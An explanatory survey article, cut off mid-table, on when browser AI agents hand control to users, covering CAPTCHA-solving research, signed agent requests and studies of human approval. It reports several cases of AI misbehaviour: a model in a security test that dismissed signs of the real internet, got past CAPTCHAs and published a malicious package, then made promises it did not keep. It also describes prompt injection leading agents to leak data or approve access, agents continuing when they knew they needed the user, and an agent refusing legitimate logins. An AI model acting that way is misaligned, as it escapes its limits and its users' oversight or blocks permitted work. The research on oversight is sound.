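Training made Gemma less likely than the general-purpose models to predict an intervention, but no better at identifying when people stepped in. It correctly predicted as many interventions as GPT-4o, with less than a quarter of the false alarms. A program that never asked for help would match its 85.3% accuracy, because most steps had no intervention. One that always asked would get a higher F1 score for interventions than GPT-4o or Claude.

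Whether people step in doesn't depend only on whether an agent needs them, so these low scores do not show that the models are unsafe. Some participants took over late and finished the task themselves. Others never intervened, and the researchers left them out of the test because there was nothing to predict. A person in that group might have missed an error that an attentive user would have caught, and a model that learned to imitate that person would not flag it either.

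The researchers also built a Chrome extension that asks for input only when their model predicts an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the earlier agent, though only four of them had used both versions. The ratings are encouraging evidence that better timing makes an agent more pleasant to use, but the study didn't measure missed handoffs, so it doesn't show that the extension catches more errors.

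### One login and one checkout

Suppose an agent in a remote browser reaches the railway's login page and later its checkout. None of these studies ran all four methods on the same two pages, but their definitions and reported errors suggest where each method would go wrong.

| Method | Likely error at the login | Likely error at the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted rule about unclear choices | Continues, because signing in involves no unclear choice | Overlooks a second ticket at the same price and buys the first |
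| Risk classifier that stops at high-risk actions | Continues, if it rates signing in as easy to undo | Stops at a "Checkout" button that only opens the next page |
| Lower threshold for the same classifier | Stops, but also stops at harmless account settings | Stops at the basket, at "Checkout" and again at payment |
| Training on examples of stopping | Continues, if the page looks unlike its training examples | Stops for approval even if the user has already approved this exact ticket |

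Measuring risk by consequences can miss logins, because signing in causes no damage by itself and the user can log out afterwards. The user still needs to take over to keep the password secret. A developer could add a line about passwords to a rule in the agent's prompt. Ordinary software can also detect most login forms, since web pages normally mark password fields in their code.

Training also has a gap at logins. Microsoft chose many of Fara-7B's training tasks because an agent could complete them without logging in, although it says it trained the model to stop at logins. In a separate set of 13 tests with deceptive or harmful content, Fara-7B stopped at a dialog for permission or a passkey (a login method that replaces the password), which is slight evidence that it learned to do so.

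At a checkout, the methods differ mostly in which click they treat as needing the user. Stopping at both "Checkout" and "Pay" wastes perhaps half a minute of the user's time. If the agent stops at neither and the railway has a saved card, it buys the ticket without the user stepping in. Failing to stop at a login usually does less harm, because an agent without the password gets stuck, unless it can find the password elsewhere, such as in the user's prompt.

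A sensible design would therefore combine methods. Software could look for password fields, a classifier could check clicks on shopping sites, and the agent could ask the user about choices such as which of two equally cheap tickets to buy.

### Three reasons for a missed handoff

An agent that buys a ticket without asking may have failed to recognize the page, misjudged the consequence of the click, or recognized that it needed the user and continued anyway. These failures need different fixes, so a developer who knows only the agent's recall cannot tell which one to make.

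An agent may fail to recognize a checkout or login page, perhaps because the sign-in form appears in a small window over a timetable or the price is below the visible part of the page. In WebGuard's tests, untrained models were generally more accurate with a text outline than with a screenshot, which suggests that reading the page was part of their difficulty. Better vision or a second source of information about the page could help.

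An agent can also recognize a checkout but misjudge what a click will do. The false alarms over the "Checkout" button are one example. A more dangerous error is to assume "Continue" leads to another page of the form when it charges the card. Zheng and colleagues suggest making classifiers better at simulating the effects of actions. In their tests, training on labeled clicks helped, though less on unfamiliar kinds of site.

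Hossen (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in *The Agent Clicks Approve* and found that hostile text on a page can also lead browser agents to approve access requests themselves.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognized that it needed the user but continued anyway. The remedy is to take that choice away from the agent, as Magentic-UI's guard does, because better recognition will not solve the problem.

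The tests described here rarely separate the three failures. WebGuard comes closest, because the model is given the page and the proposed action and only has to judge the risk. But it doesn't test whether an agent would obey its own warning. Fara-7B's test records only whether the agent stopped, so any of the three failures could have caused the unapproved post.

A fuller test could pause the agent just before the click and ask what page it is on, what the click will do and whether the user has agreed. The researchers could then run the task again without those questions and see whether the agent stops on its own. They would need both runs because the questions might make the agent more careful.

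### Results for newer models

Most of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. *Morae* tested GPT-4o and Operator, and the newest general-purpose models in WebGuard are o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The CowCorpus study appeared in February 2026 but used Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's figures for newer models come from different tasks and rules, so they cannot be used to update these results.

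Newer models probably read pages better than GPT-4o did, which should reduce errors from overlooking a form or a second ticket. It is less certain that they judge risk better. In WebGuard, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning were generally more accurate than models without it, but they tended to miss more high-risk actions. Researchers could test whether current models judge risk better fairly easily by running them on WebGuard's public set of labeled actions.

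## CAPTCHA experiments: what agents can solve and when they hand over

The railway's site might ask the ticket-buying agent to pick the photographs with bicycles from a grid. Whether the agent may solve this puzzle depends on the website's rules and those of the company behind the agent. Researchers have often measured whether agents can solve such puzzles, but there is much less evidence on whether agents stop when the rules require a person.

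A test of one of these questions can mislead about the others. In most of the experiments below, an agent that always handed CAPTCHAs to the user would score zero, and so would an agent that broke the rule and attempted every CAPTCHA but solved none.

### Puzzles, checkboxes and background scores

In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) studied four widely used products for keeping out automated visitors. They also searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one of the four on 35,786 of them.

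| Product | What the visitor sees | What mainly decides the outcome | Share of the sites found |
|---|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha | A picture puzzle | The answer | 3% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | A checkbox, or nothing at first | Background signals, then a picture puzzle if they are inconclusive | 25% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | A checkbox, or nothing | Background checks of the browser | 5% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Nothing | A score for the visit | 67% |

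The search missed many sites, because owners usually put these products on login, sign-up and checkout pages.

In a visible puzzle, the visitor picks out images, drags a piece into place or holds down a button. Ticking a checkbox proves very little, because any program can do it, so the service relies on what it can observe about the browser and the visitor's behavior. If that looks ordinary, the service accepts the tick; otherwise, reCAPTCHA v2 shows a puzzle.

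reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visit from 0.0 to 1.0 in the background, without showing a checkbox. By default, a website accepts visits that score at least 0.5. Its owner decides how to handle lower scores, for example by blocking the visitor or asking for another proof of identity.

An agent can therefore pass or fail a CAPTCHA without any puzzle appearing. This makes handoffs harder, because an agent trained to call the user when a CAPTCHA appears has nothing to recognize on a page that uses only a background score. If the login is rejected, both the agent and the user might think the password was wrong.

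### Scores on visible puzzles

In May 2025, agents were still poor at CAPTCHA puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, including sliders, counting tasks and icons to click in a given order. It leaves out distorted text because simple programs could already read it. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, Browser-Use running OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and the other eight models scored between 5% and 25%. Each agent tried one puzzle of each type, so o3's score seems to be eight successes in 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 61%.

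Newer models do much better on some of the same puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports success rates of 80% to 90% on "Bingo", an Open CaptchaWorld puzzle type in which the agent must apply a written rule to a set of pictures. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 reached 100% on a type in which the agent must find a particular animal. The paper uses these examples to argue for a harder kind of CAPTCHA, so they probably show agents at their best.

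In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, first on clean pages and then under more difficult conditions.

| Test | Best model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Open CaptchaWorld, 2025 | o3 | 40.0% |
| HLL, clean pages | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% |
| HLL, pages with distracting content | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% |
| HLL, harder versions of five types | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% |
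| HLL, eight types with the solving process also checked | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% |

The two tests use different puzzles, so the rise from 40.0% to 90.0% is only a rough sign of progress. The last row is probably the best guide to performance on real websites. In that test, a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle properly. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8% on the same eight puzzle types, often because it found the answer but did not enter it in a way the test accepted. Song and colleagues wrote the rules for acceptable behavior, and a real service's could be stricter or looser.

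Accuracy also varied greatly by CAPTCHA type. Four of the five leading models transcribed distorted text perfectly, and the fifth was right 98% of the time. The best model at clicking icons in order succeeded only 55.5% of the time. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher.

### The Broken Gates experiments

Ousat and colleagues tested agents on live versions of the four products. They built seven login pages with easy and hard versions of hCaptcha, and visible and invisible versions of reCAPTCHA v2 and Turnstile. They told each agent to log in and solve any challenge it met. An attempt succeeded only if the login went through, which they checked on the final page rather than relying on the agent's report.

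They first ran six agents in their standard form, with 20 attempts at each page:

- The cloud versions of Browser-Use and Skyvern got past hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2. Both companies document built-in CAPTCHA solving. Some of the hard hCaptcha puzzles still defeated agents.
- Manus, a commercial agent, never succeeded on any page. BrowserOS, a browser with a built-in agent, often found the puzzle but could not complete it.
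- NanoBrowser, an extension that works in the user's own Chrome, was the only agent to pass reCAPTCHA v3 consistently. It also passed the invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2 in all 20 attempts, and no puzzle appeared.
- Comet, Perplexity's browser, declined every attempt.

A second experiment showed that NanoBrowser's advantage came from working in a browser that the service already trusted, not from better reasoning. The researchers tested four agents, including versions of Browser-Use and Skyvern that they ran themselves, and changed only the browser. In browsers without an established history, reCAPTCHA v3 gave all four agents a score of 0.1 and rejected them every time. In a browser with an established account and a record of ordinary use, it accepted each one in 18 to 20 of 20 attempts, and the few failures came from agents that did not finish the login.

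Changing the language model did not affect the score. Between 55% and 99% of attempts reached the end of the login, depending on the model and agent, and all of those scored at least 0.9. A more capable model would finish more logins but would not raise the score for the same browser.

The other products were less consistent. Even in the established browser, invisible reCAPTCHA v2 let through only two of the four agents. Turnstile let one agent through in every browser and blocked another in all of them. No single trait of "seeming human" explains all these results.

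The experiments covered only desktop Chrome, and the companies can change their scoring at any time. A busy shop might also configure the same products differently. The prompt told the agents to solve any challenge, so the results mostly measure ability. Only Comet's refusals provide evidence about whether an agent will decline to solve one.

### When a takeover does not help

A takeover helps only if a person can pass the check that stopped the agent, which is often true of visible puzzles. In a test for Android Authority's *Welcome to dystopia* (2025), ChatGPT agent recognized a press-and-hold check on Walmart's site and asked the user to take over. The user held the button, and the agent had access to the shop about ten seconds later.

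Human takeover may not fix a low background score, because the person's clicks reach the website through the same remote browser, which still runs in a data center and may have little history. The user's mouse movements might raise the score somewhat, but they can't supply the missing history. reCAPTCHA v3 also has no box for the user to tick. A user could therefore take over, enter the correct password and still fail to log in.

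Ousat and colleagues did not test human takeovers, so how often this happens is unknown. But two-thirds of the sites where they found a CAPTCHA product used reCAPTCHA v3, and all four agents scored 0.1 on it in the unfamiliar browsers. The problem could be common on sites that act on a low score.

Logging in on the user's own computer does not solve it either, because the session doesn't carry over to the remote browser. The user can finish the task personally or give it to a local agent. Another takeover request from the remote agent only wastes more of the user's time. After a second rejection, the agent would do better to tell the user that the site may be refusing the remote browser.

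### Who is supposed to solve the CAPTCHA

OpenAI's early rule was that users should solve CAPTCHAs themselves, and it trained Operator to ask them to take over. But in July 2025, reports described Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, clicking an "I am not a robot" box by itself.

Under Operator's rule, the agent should have handed that checkbox to the user. The click is weaker evidence that the agent can solve CAPTCHAs, because services judge a checkbox mostly from background signals, and a successful click may only mean that the service accepted the browser. The reports also don't establish how often the agent clicked such boxes. A few weeks later, the same product handed Walmart's check to the user. Perhaps a screen requiring a long press was easier for it to recognize as a human check than a small box in a form, but two cases are too few to tell.

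Companies now have different rules, and some are unclear.

| Product | Who completes the CAPTCHA |
|---|---|
| Operator (withdrawn) | The user, in a takeover |
| OpenAI's tools for developers | The agent, if the user confirms at the time |
| Google's computer-use API | Unclear, because the sample instructions forbid the agent to try but also tell it to ask first |
| Amazon Nova Act | A person, if the developer has set up handoffs |
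| Claude in Chrome | Not Claude, judging by its refusals in one test |

OpenAI says the ChatGPT Work agent asks the user to take over if it gets stuck. That rule would cover a CAPTCHA the agent cannot solve, but not necessarily one it can. OpenAI's guide for website owners, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, explains how to let the agent onto their sites but sets no rule on CAPTCHAs.

### Whether agents stop

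*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a study of how websites can detect agents, provides the clearest evidence of an agent declining to solve a CAPTCHA. Claude in Chrome refused to solve one made by the company Prosopo in all 20 attempts. Agents running Claude models sometimes cited guidelines against getting around human checks. With only 20 attempts, the true refusal rate could be as low as about 84%. The rate may also be lower with other CAPTCHAs, because refusals were especially common with this one.

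Claude seems to refuse because of rules rather than a lack of ability. In *HLL*, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the eight models at solving puzzles on clean pages.

Other agents failed at the challenge and kept going. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly or tried to open an account with Prosopo using made-up details. When Turnstile blocked ChatGPT agent, the agent sometimes went to the researchers' other test sites and clicked buttons there, which did not help. A user would have wanted a message once the agent was stuck. These observations don't include how often each behavior occurred.

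If an agent refuses a step without offering the user control, the user has to work out what to do next, whereas a handoff lets the task continue. Comet went further in *Broken Gates* and refused to fill in or submit the login forms, on the grounds that this might bypass authentication. In ordinary use this refusal would be a mistake, because a person who asks an agent to log in to their own account is not bypassing anything.

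#### Mythos 5 and the PyPI sign-up page

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The incident that Anthropic found most worrying also involved CAPTCHAs. Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos 5 to hack a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that it did. The model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and needed an account to do so.

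PyPI's sign-up page had bot protection. The model noted that this "smells like the REAL internet", then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and continued. It failed challenges involving letters, crocodiles and frogs before passing, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you*. Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026) reports that it never got past a slider at another service, where it was trying to get a phone number.

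Infobae reports that hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript concern CAPTCHAs, while Inc. Russia reports about 150. The model spent a great deal of effort on the CAPTCHAs but got past them. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it.

To test what would have made the model stop, Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcript with an added reminder to leave alone any system the task did not name. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in the transcript. It stopped in 40% when the reminder was three turns old, and never stopped without one.

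The reminder was about the limits of the task and did not mention CAPTCHAs. A hacking exercise with no user present also differs greatly from buying a train ticket, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, so the percentages do not apply to shopping agents. But if instructions become less effective in a similar way during ordinary tasks, a rule about CAPTCHAs given at the start of a long task may have less effect by the time the agent encounters one.

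The model's own promises didn't predict its behavior any better. In another replay, Anthropic paused the model near the sign-up page and questioned it, and it said it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine. In the actual run, it had gone on to look for a phone number to pass an email provider's check.

A developer could have ordinary software look for CAPTCHAs instead of relying on the model's memory. Ousat and colleagues found CAPTCHAs on landing pages by searching for the scripts that load them. The program that runs an agent could do the same, then pause the agent or repeat the rule. This might also reveal background scoring that the model cannot see.

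### The website's case and the user's case

Websites have good reasons to check that a visitor is human. Song and colleagues explain that automated programs can create fake accounts, copy protected content, send spam and abuse promotions. Programs can also try stolen passwords on one site after another. Ousat and colleagues cite the internet company Akamai, which counted 193 billion such attempts in 2024. A ten-second check is a small burden for one customer but a large one for somebody who wants to open 100,000 accounts.

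A user's permission does not settle whether an agent should solve a CAPTCHA, especially where a website's rules depend on counting people. If a concert hall sells two tickets to each person, a reseller with 1,000 agents can get around the limit even though someone authorized each agent.

A user can argue that the agent does only what they could do themselves. Someone entitled to buy a ticket gains nothing from having to identify bicycles in a CAPTCHA first. Picture puzzles are worst for blind users, who might benefit most from an agent. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents must solve CAPTCHAs on their own to work on shopping and login pages.

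Puzzles also do a poor job of keeping out determined abusers. Ousat and colleagues tested seven paid CAPTCHA-solving services. All seven solved reCAPTCHA v2 on every attempt, but their average success rate on reCAPTCHA v3 was only 23%. Anon, which has a commercial interest in admitting agents, argues that CAPTCHAs let abusive bots through and stop honest agents that identify themselves. CAPTCHAs also turn away people. United Nations University cites a case in which the completion rate for a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after its owner replaced the CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection.

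Websites have good reason to replace weak CAPTCHAs, but that doesn't justify agents in solving them, because a site cannot tell an honest agent that does so from the abusers it is trying to exclude. What should replace them depends on what the site needs. A railway that only wants to prevent abuse might accept an agent from a known company that keeps to sensible limits. A concert hall that rations tickets would still need to know how many people the agents were acting for.

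### Signed requests with Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself without a challenge. The agent's company holds a secret digital key and publishes a matching public key. The agent's browser signs each request with the secret key. The website, or a security company working for it, checks the signature against the public key. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature.

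OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT Work's cloud browser in this way. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which deliver or protect web pages for many site owners, check the signatures automatically. Site owners on Vercel don't have to configure anything to admit the agent, while those using the other three can add a rule that allows it.

Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a remote browser for developers, supports the same method. *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*, a post on the feature republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, gives an example of a rule more selective than an ordinary CAPTCHA, which only lets a visitor through or keeps them out. A supplier could allow a finance company's agents 100 requests a minute, forbid them to create accounts and block all other signed agents.

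A signature reduces CAPTCHAs only on sites that accept it. It also makes an agent easier to block, because the site no longer has to guess what the visitor is. OpenAI warns that a legitimate request may fail if an intermediate server strips the signature.

The signature shows that a request came from ChatGPT, but not which user sent it, whether that user agreed to the purchase, or whether the same person is behind 50 other requests. If a prompt injection misleads the agent, its harmful requests will also carry a valid signature.

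The method also does not cover every agent. A developer of abusive bots has no reason to sign, and a local agent in the user's own Chrome may look much like the user. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explores recognizing agents by their behavior or by a challenge designed for them. The study recorded 720 visits to shopping sites by 12 people, six types of simple bot and three types of agent. It describes agent verification as a still-developing idea.

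If the railway accepted signed agents, the user buying a ticket to Edinburgh might never have to take over to solve a CAPTCHA. They would still have to sign in and approve the payment, because OpenAI's signature proves nothing about the account holder.

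## Studies of people: attention, habit and taking back control

An approval request protects users only if they notice when something in it is wrong. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people whose job was to check or approve an agent's work usually caught between 40% and 75% of the errors and unwanted actions. People who were just trying to finish a task with an agent's help noticed far less.

### Approving or denying one action

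Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is the right recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who sees only the request has little reason to refuse.

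*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used requests like this to compare four approval prompts. The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Each volunteer received 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
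| A short description of the action | 54 of 120 (45%) | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 68 of 120 (57%) | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 81 of 120 (68%) | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 91 of 120 (76%) | 86% | 33 seconds |

With the short description, people approved more than half of the harmful requests. Even with the fullest prompt, they approved almost a quarter.

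*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an assistant handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones.

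That average combines very different results. Of the 34 people, 27 stopped the assistant from announcing publicly that the user was traveling, but only four stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm the flight. Many of those who allowed the call may have read the request and approved of it, so the 60% partly measures preference. A ticket for the wrong day is a clearer case, because nobody who noticed the mistake would want it.

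### Checking work the agent has finished

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once in Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research system. One task was to calculate how much a family would save on four aquarium visits by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

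Another participant ordered a pizza and read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held two.

In the third study, 12 new participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They could use a browser and had about five minutes for each answer. Some answers came with Magentic-UI's usual record of the agent's steps, and others came with a redesigned version that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

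Overall accuracy was 73% with the usual record and 77% with the new design. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either design. The gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected when they used the usual record. People found errors faster with the new design, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

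People catch errors much more easily when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They readily identified faults that made a check fail, but often missed faults that passed the checks, while remaining confident in the result. Online purchases have the same problem. A declined card produces an error message, but booking a ticket for the wrong day leads to the same confirmation page as booking the right one.

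People notice even less when they have no reason to expect trouble. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing transportation for a trip, with agents they had secretly manipulated. The agent for the trip, for example, inflated one company's price to push another company's service. Few participants saw anything odd when their only warning was a notice at the start.

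### Watching an agent work

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing watch mode. Its test sites contained 16 dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator in eight others, without being told what the study was about.

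Participants supervised Operator by watching a recording of it. They could let the recording play to approve the agent's actions, pause it as if the agent had asked for confirmation, or skip the task to refuse.

Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the trap 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising Operator. Supervision produced better results on 10 patterns, the same on four and worse on two. Much of the improvement probably came from Operator itself, since it had avoided 11 of the patterns without help in an earlier test.

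On the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user, so the person's decision mattered more. Supervising participants avoided those traps 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. The rate ranged from 25% on a site that forced visitors to register to 82% on one with a misleading question. Each figure comes from only about a dozen people.

Supervising Operator also led people to focus on the item it had selected and pay less attention to the rest of the page. One participant accepted its choice of trash bags, but later looked at the site again and thought the bags might be too small. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the page as it changed, and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

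Participants were mostly passive until the agent did something unexpected, but they almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them about it, for example before placing an order. This is a good reason to use a confirmation instead of watch mode at any step the agent can reliably recognize.

### Recall multiplied by catch rate

The share of wrong actions that confirmations stop is the agent's recall multiplied by the user's catch rate. At the 92% recall that OpenAI first reported for Operator, a user who catches 90% of errors stops

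0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 83%

of wrong actions. A user who catches half of them stops only the 46% calculated earlier. The table applies the same recall to catch rates from the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, Yan and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

| What the person had to do | Catch rate | Wrong actions stopped at 92% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a request with a statement of its combined effect | 76% | 70% |
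| Approve every action in a simulated day | 60% | 55% |
| Check a finished answer | 54% | 50% |
| Judge a request from a short description | 45% | 41% |

The tasks differed too much for these figures to forecast how any product would perform, but the figures indicate that most of the protection is lost when users miss errors. If a user catches half the errors, an agent with perfect recall would raise the share stopped from 46% to 50%. If the user caught 75% instead, the share would rise to 69% without any change to the agent. In OpenAI's tests of financial transactions, recall was already close to 100%, so a shopper's protection depends almost entirely on what the shopper notices.

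Raising recall can also lower the catch rate. In the invented example from the first section, the cautious agent had 96% recall but stopped 120 times in 1,000 steps, while the sparing one had 80% recall and stopped 50 times. If the extra interruptions cut the user's catch rate by more than a sixth, for example from 72% to 58%, the cautious agent would prevent fewer errors overall.

The 92% recall is for all risky actions, not just wrong ones. An agent that misreads a page might choose the wrong ticket and also fail to recognize that the next click buys it. Recall would then be lowest for wrong actions, when the user most needs to be asked.

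Having the user watch the agent throughout adds little at this level of recall. If the user catches half of the errors in confirmation requests, 46% of all errors are caught. Also catching one in five of the errors that the agent never asks about raises the total to 47.6%. Watching adds much more where recall is low, as it may be on an email site.

### Long periods with nothing wrong

Psychologists call sustained attention to rare events vigilance. In classic experiments, people watched a display for occasional signals and tended to miss more as the session went on. Dissanayake and colleagues review related research on automation, in which reliable systems made people complacent and less inclined to monitor them. Automating routine work also took away some of the experience people needed to step in.

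A person watching a good browser agent is in much the same position. If the agent makes one serious mistake in 50 tasks of five minutes each, the user watches more than four hours of correct work for every mistake. The recent experiments did not recreate this rarity, since every site in Tang's study contained a dark pattern and half of the requests in Hossain's were harmful.

Participants in those experiments may therefore have been unusually suspicious. In Hossain's study, people with the fullest prompt refused 14% of legitimate requests. Few shoppers would refuse that many correct orders, so catch rates at home could well be lower. But the volunteers had no money at stake, and someone spending their own £62 might read the date more carefully.

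Older vigilance research also applies only partly to browser agents. Someone monitoring radar has to keep looking because aircraft keep moving, but a browser agent can pause, and software can record the pages it visited. The user therefore needs to watch continuously only if the agent cannot identify the important steps.

### The same prompt many times

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it many times. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar ones. They also cite a more encouraging 2013 study of browser security warnings by Akhawe and Felt, in which a warning's effect depended strongly on its design.

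Users are likely to click through both browser warnings and agent confirmations out of habit, because doing so usually causes no obvious harm. But a browser warning often concerns something the user cannot judge, such as a problem with a site's security certificate, while a purchase confirmation contains a price and a date, and the user knows what both should be. That should make the confirmation easier to take seriously, though an agent can ask for confirmation far more often than a browser shows warnings.

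In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use coding agents reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working. Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

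Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports involving agents and files, and identifies user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, agents had acted with automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effects clear. These reports cannot establish how common either problem is, but they suggest that an agent that asks for approval very often can end up with no supervision at all.

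Seeing a failure can restore attention. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had become more careful after an AI system cited a nonexistent article. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, users sometimes stopped the agent before it made a mistake, particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports that people who had not experienced a given failure rated it as less noticeable than did people who had. This difference may arise partly because people who overlooked a failure would not know they had experienced it.

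None of the approval experiments lasted long enough to measure habituation over weeks. Participants in Yan's study took about 11 minutes and those in Hossain's about 20, so the catch rates reflect only early use of an agent. A developer could measure catch rates after months of use by occasionally inserting a harmless wrong detail into a confirmation, with the user's prior agreement, and recording whether the user caught it.

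### Coming back to a paused task

Eight of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do something else while the agent worked. Every handoff then interrupts the user, who has to leave the other activity, work out what the agent has done, make a decision, and then pick up where they left off.

The decision times of 16 to 39 seconds in Hossain's study cover only part of the time an interruption takes, because the volunteers had no other task to return to. Working out what has happened can also be slow. Nine participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study found the agent's plans, text or screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to interpret. One said it was difficult to go back after missing the moment when something happened.

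Two participants suggested that the agent combine its questions into one interruption. This works for questions the agent can foresee, such as the user's budget or whether they need a flexible ticket, but it can't ask the user to choose between two equally cheap trains until it has found them.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which agents run from start to finish and users inspect only the final result. This interrupts the user least, but an early mistake may affect everything that follows. It suits a comparison of train fares but not a purchase, which the user needs to check before the agent pays.

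Research on automated driving covers a similar return to control, but under much greater pressure. When a car signals the driver to take over, the driver may have only seconds to look up, understand the traffic and steer. Like these drivers, people who take over from a browser agent have difficulty understanding a situation they have not been following. Dissanayake and colleagues cite studies in which higher levels of automation left people less able to understand what a system was doing or to intervene effectively.

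Most browser handoffs do not have the deadline that drivers face when they take back the wheel. A paused checkout can wait ten minutes while the user reads the terms, so driver takeover times are a poor guide to how long a shopper needs. A few browser handoffs do have deadlines, such as when a security code expires or a railway holds a seat for a limited time. Watch mode is closer to driving because the agent keeps working, so a user who wants to stop an email has to interrupt before the agent sends it.

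A driver has the advantage of seeing the road when they look up, while someone who answers an agent from their phone may see only the agent's description of the page.

### Whether fewer prompts help

Yan tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts. In the first, a model reviewed the 18 actions in advance. It let eight necessary ones through and sent the other 10 to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The share of prompts about actions beyond the task rose from 39% to 70%.

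With better-targeted prompts, people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight. They blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who had to approve every action, but this difference may be due to chance. The targeted prompts saved the user eight decisions without clearly improving the remaining ones. Their main benefit might appear only after weeks of use, when people who had to approve every action would have grown tired of it.

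In the second group, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask me" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. Yan added later recruits to this group who could not be assigned to the others, so assignment was not fully random.

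"Never" rules, which left nothing to decide later, worked best. They blocked all 31 unrequested actions they applied to. Such rules suit actions that the user can reject in advance, but a person who wants only some purchases cannot ban all spending.

Limits on what the agent may do without asking also need careful wording. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), attackers who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the policy limited only the size of each payment, and never when it also limited the total. The paper also simulated users who tired of prompts at different rates, and concluded that asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

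A developer could instead give the user fewer prompts with more information in each. Suppose the sparing agent from the invented example uses Hossain's most detailed prompt, and the cautious agent uses the short description.

| Agent and prompt | Stops in 1,000 steps | User's time | Wrong actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
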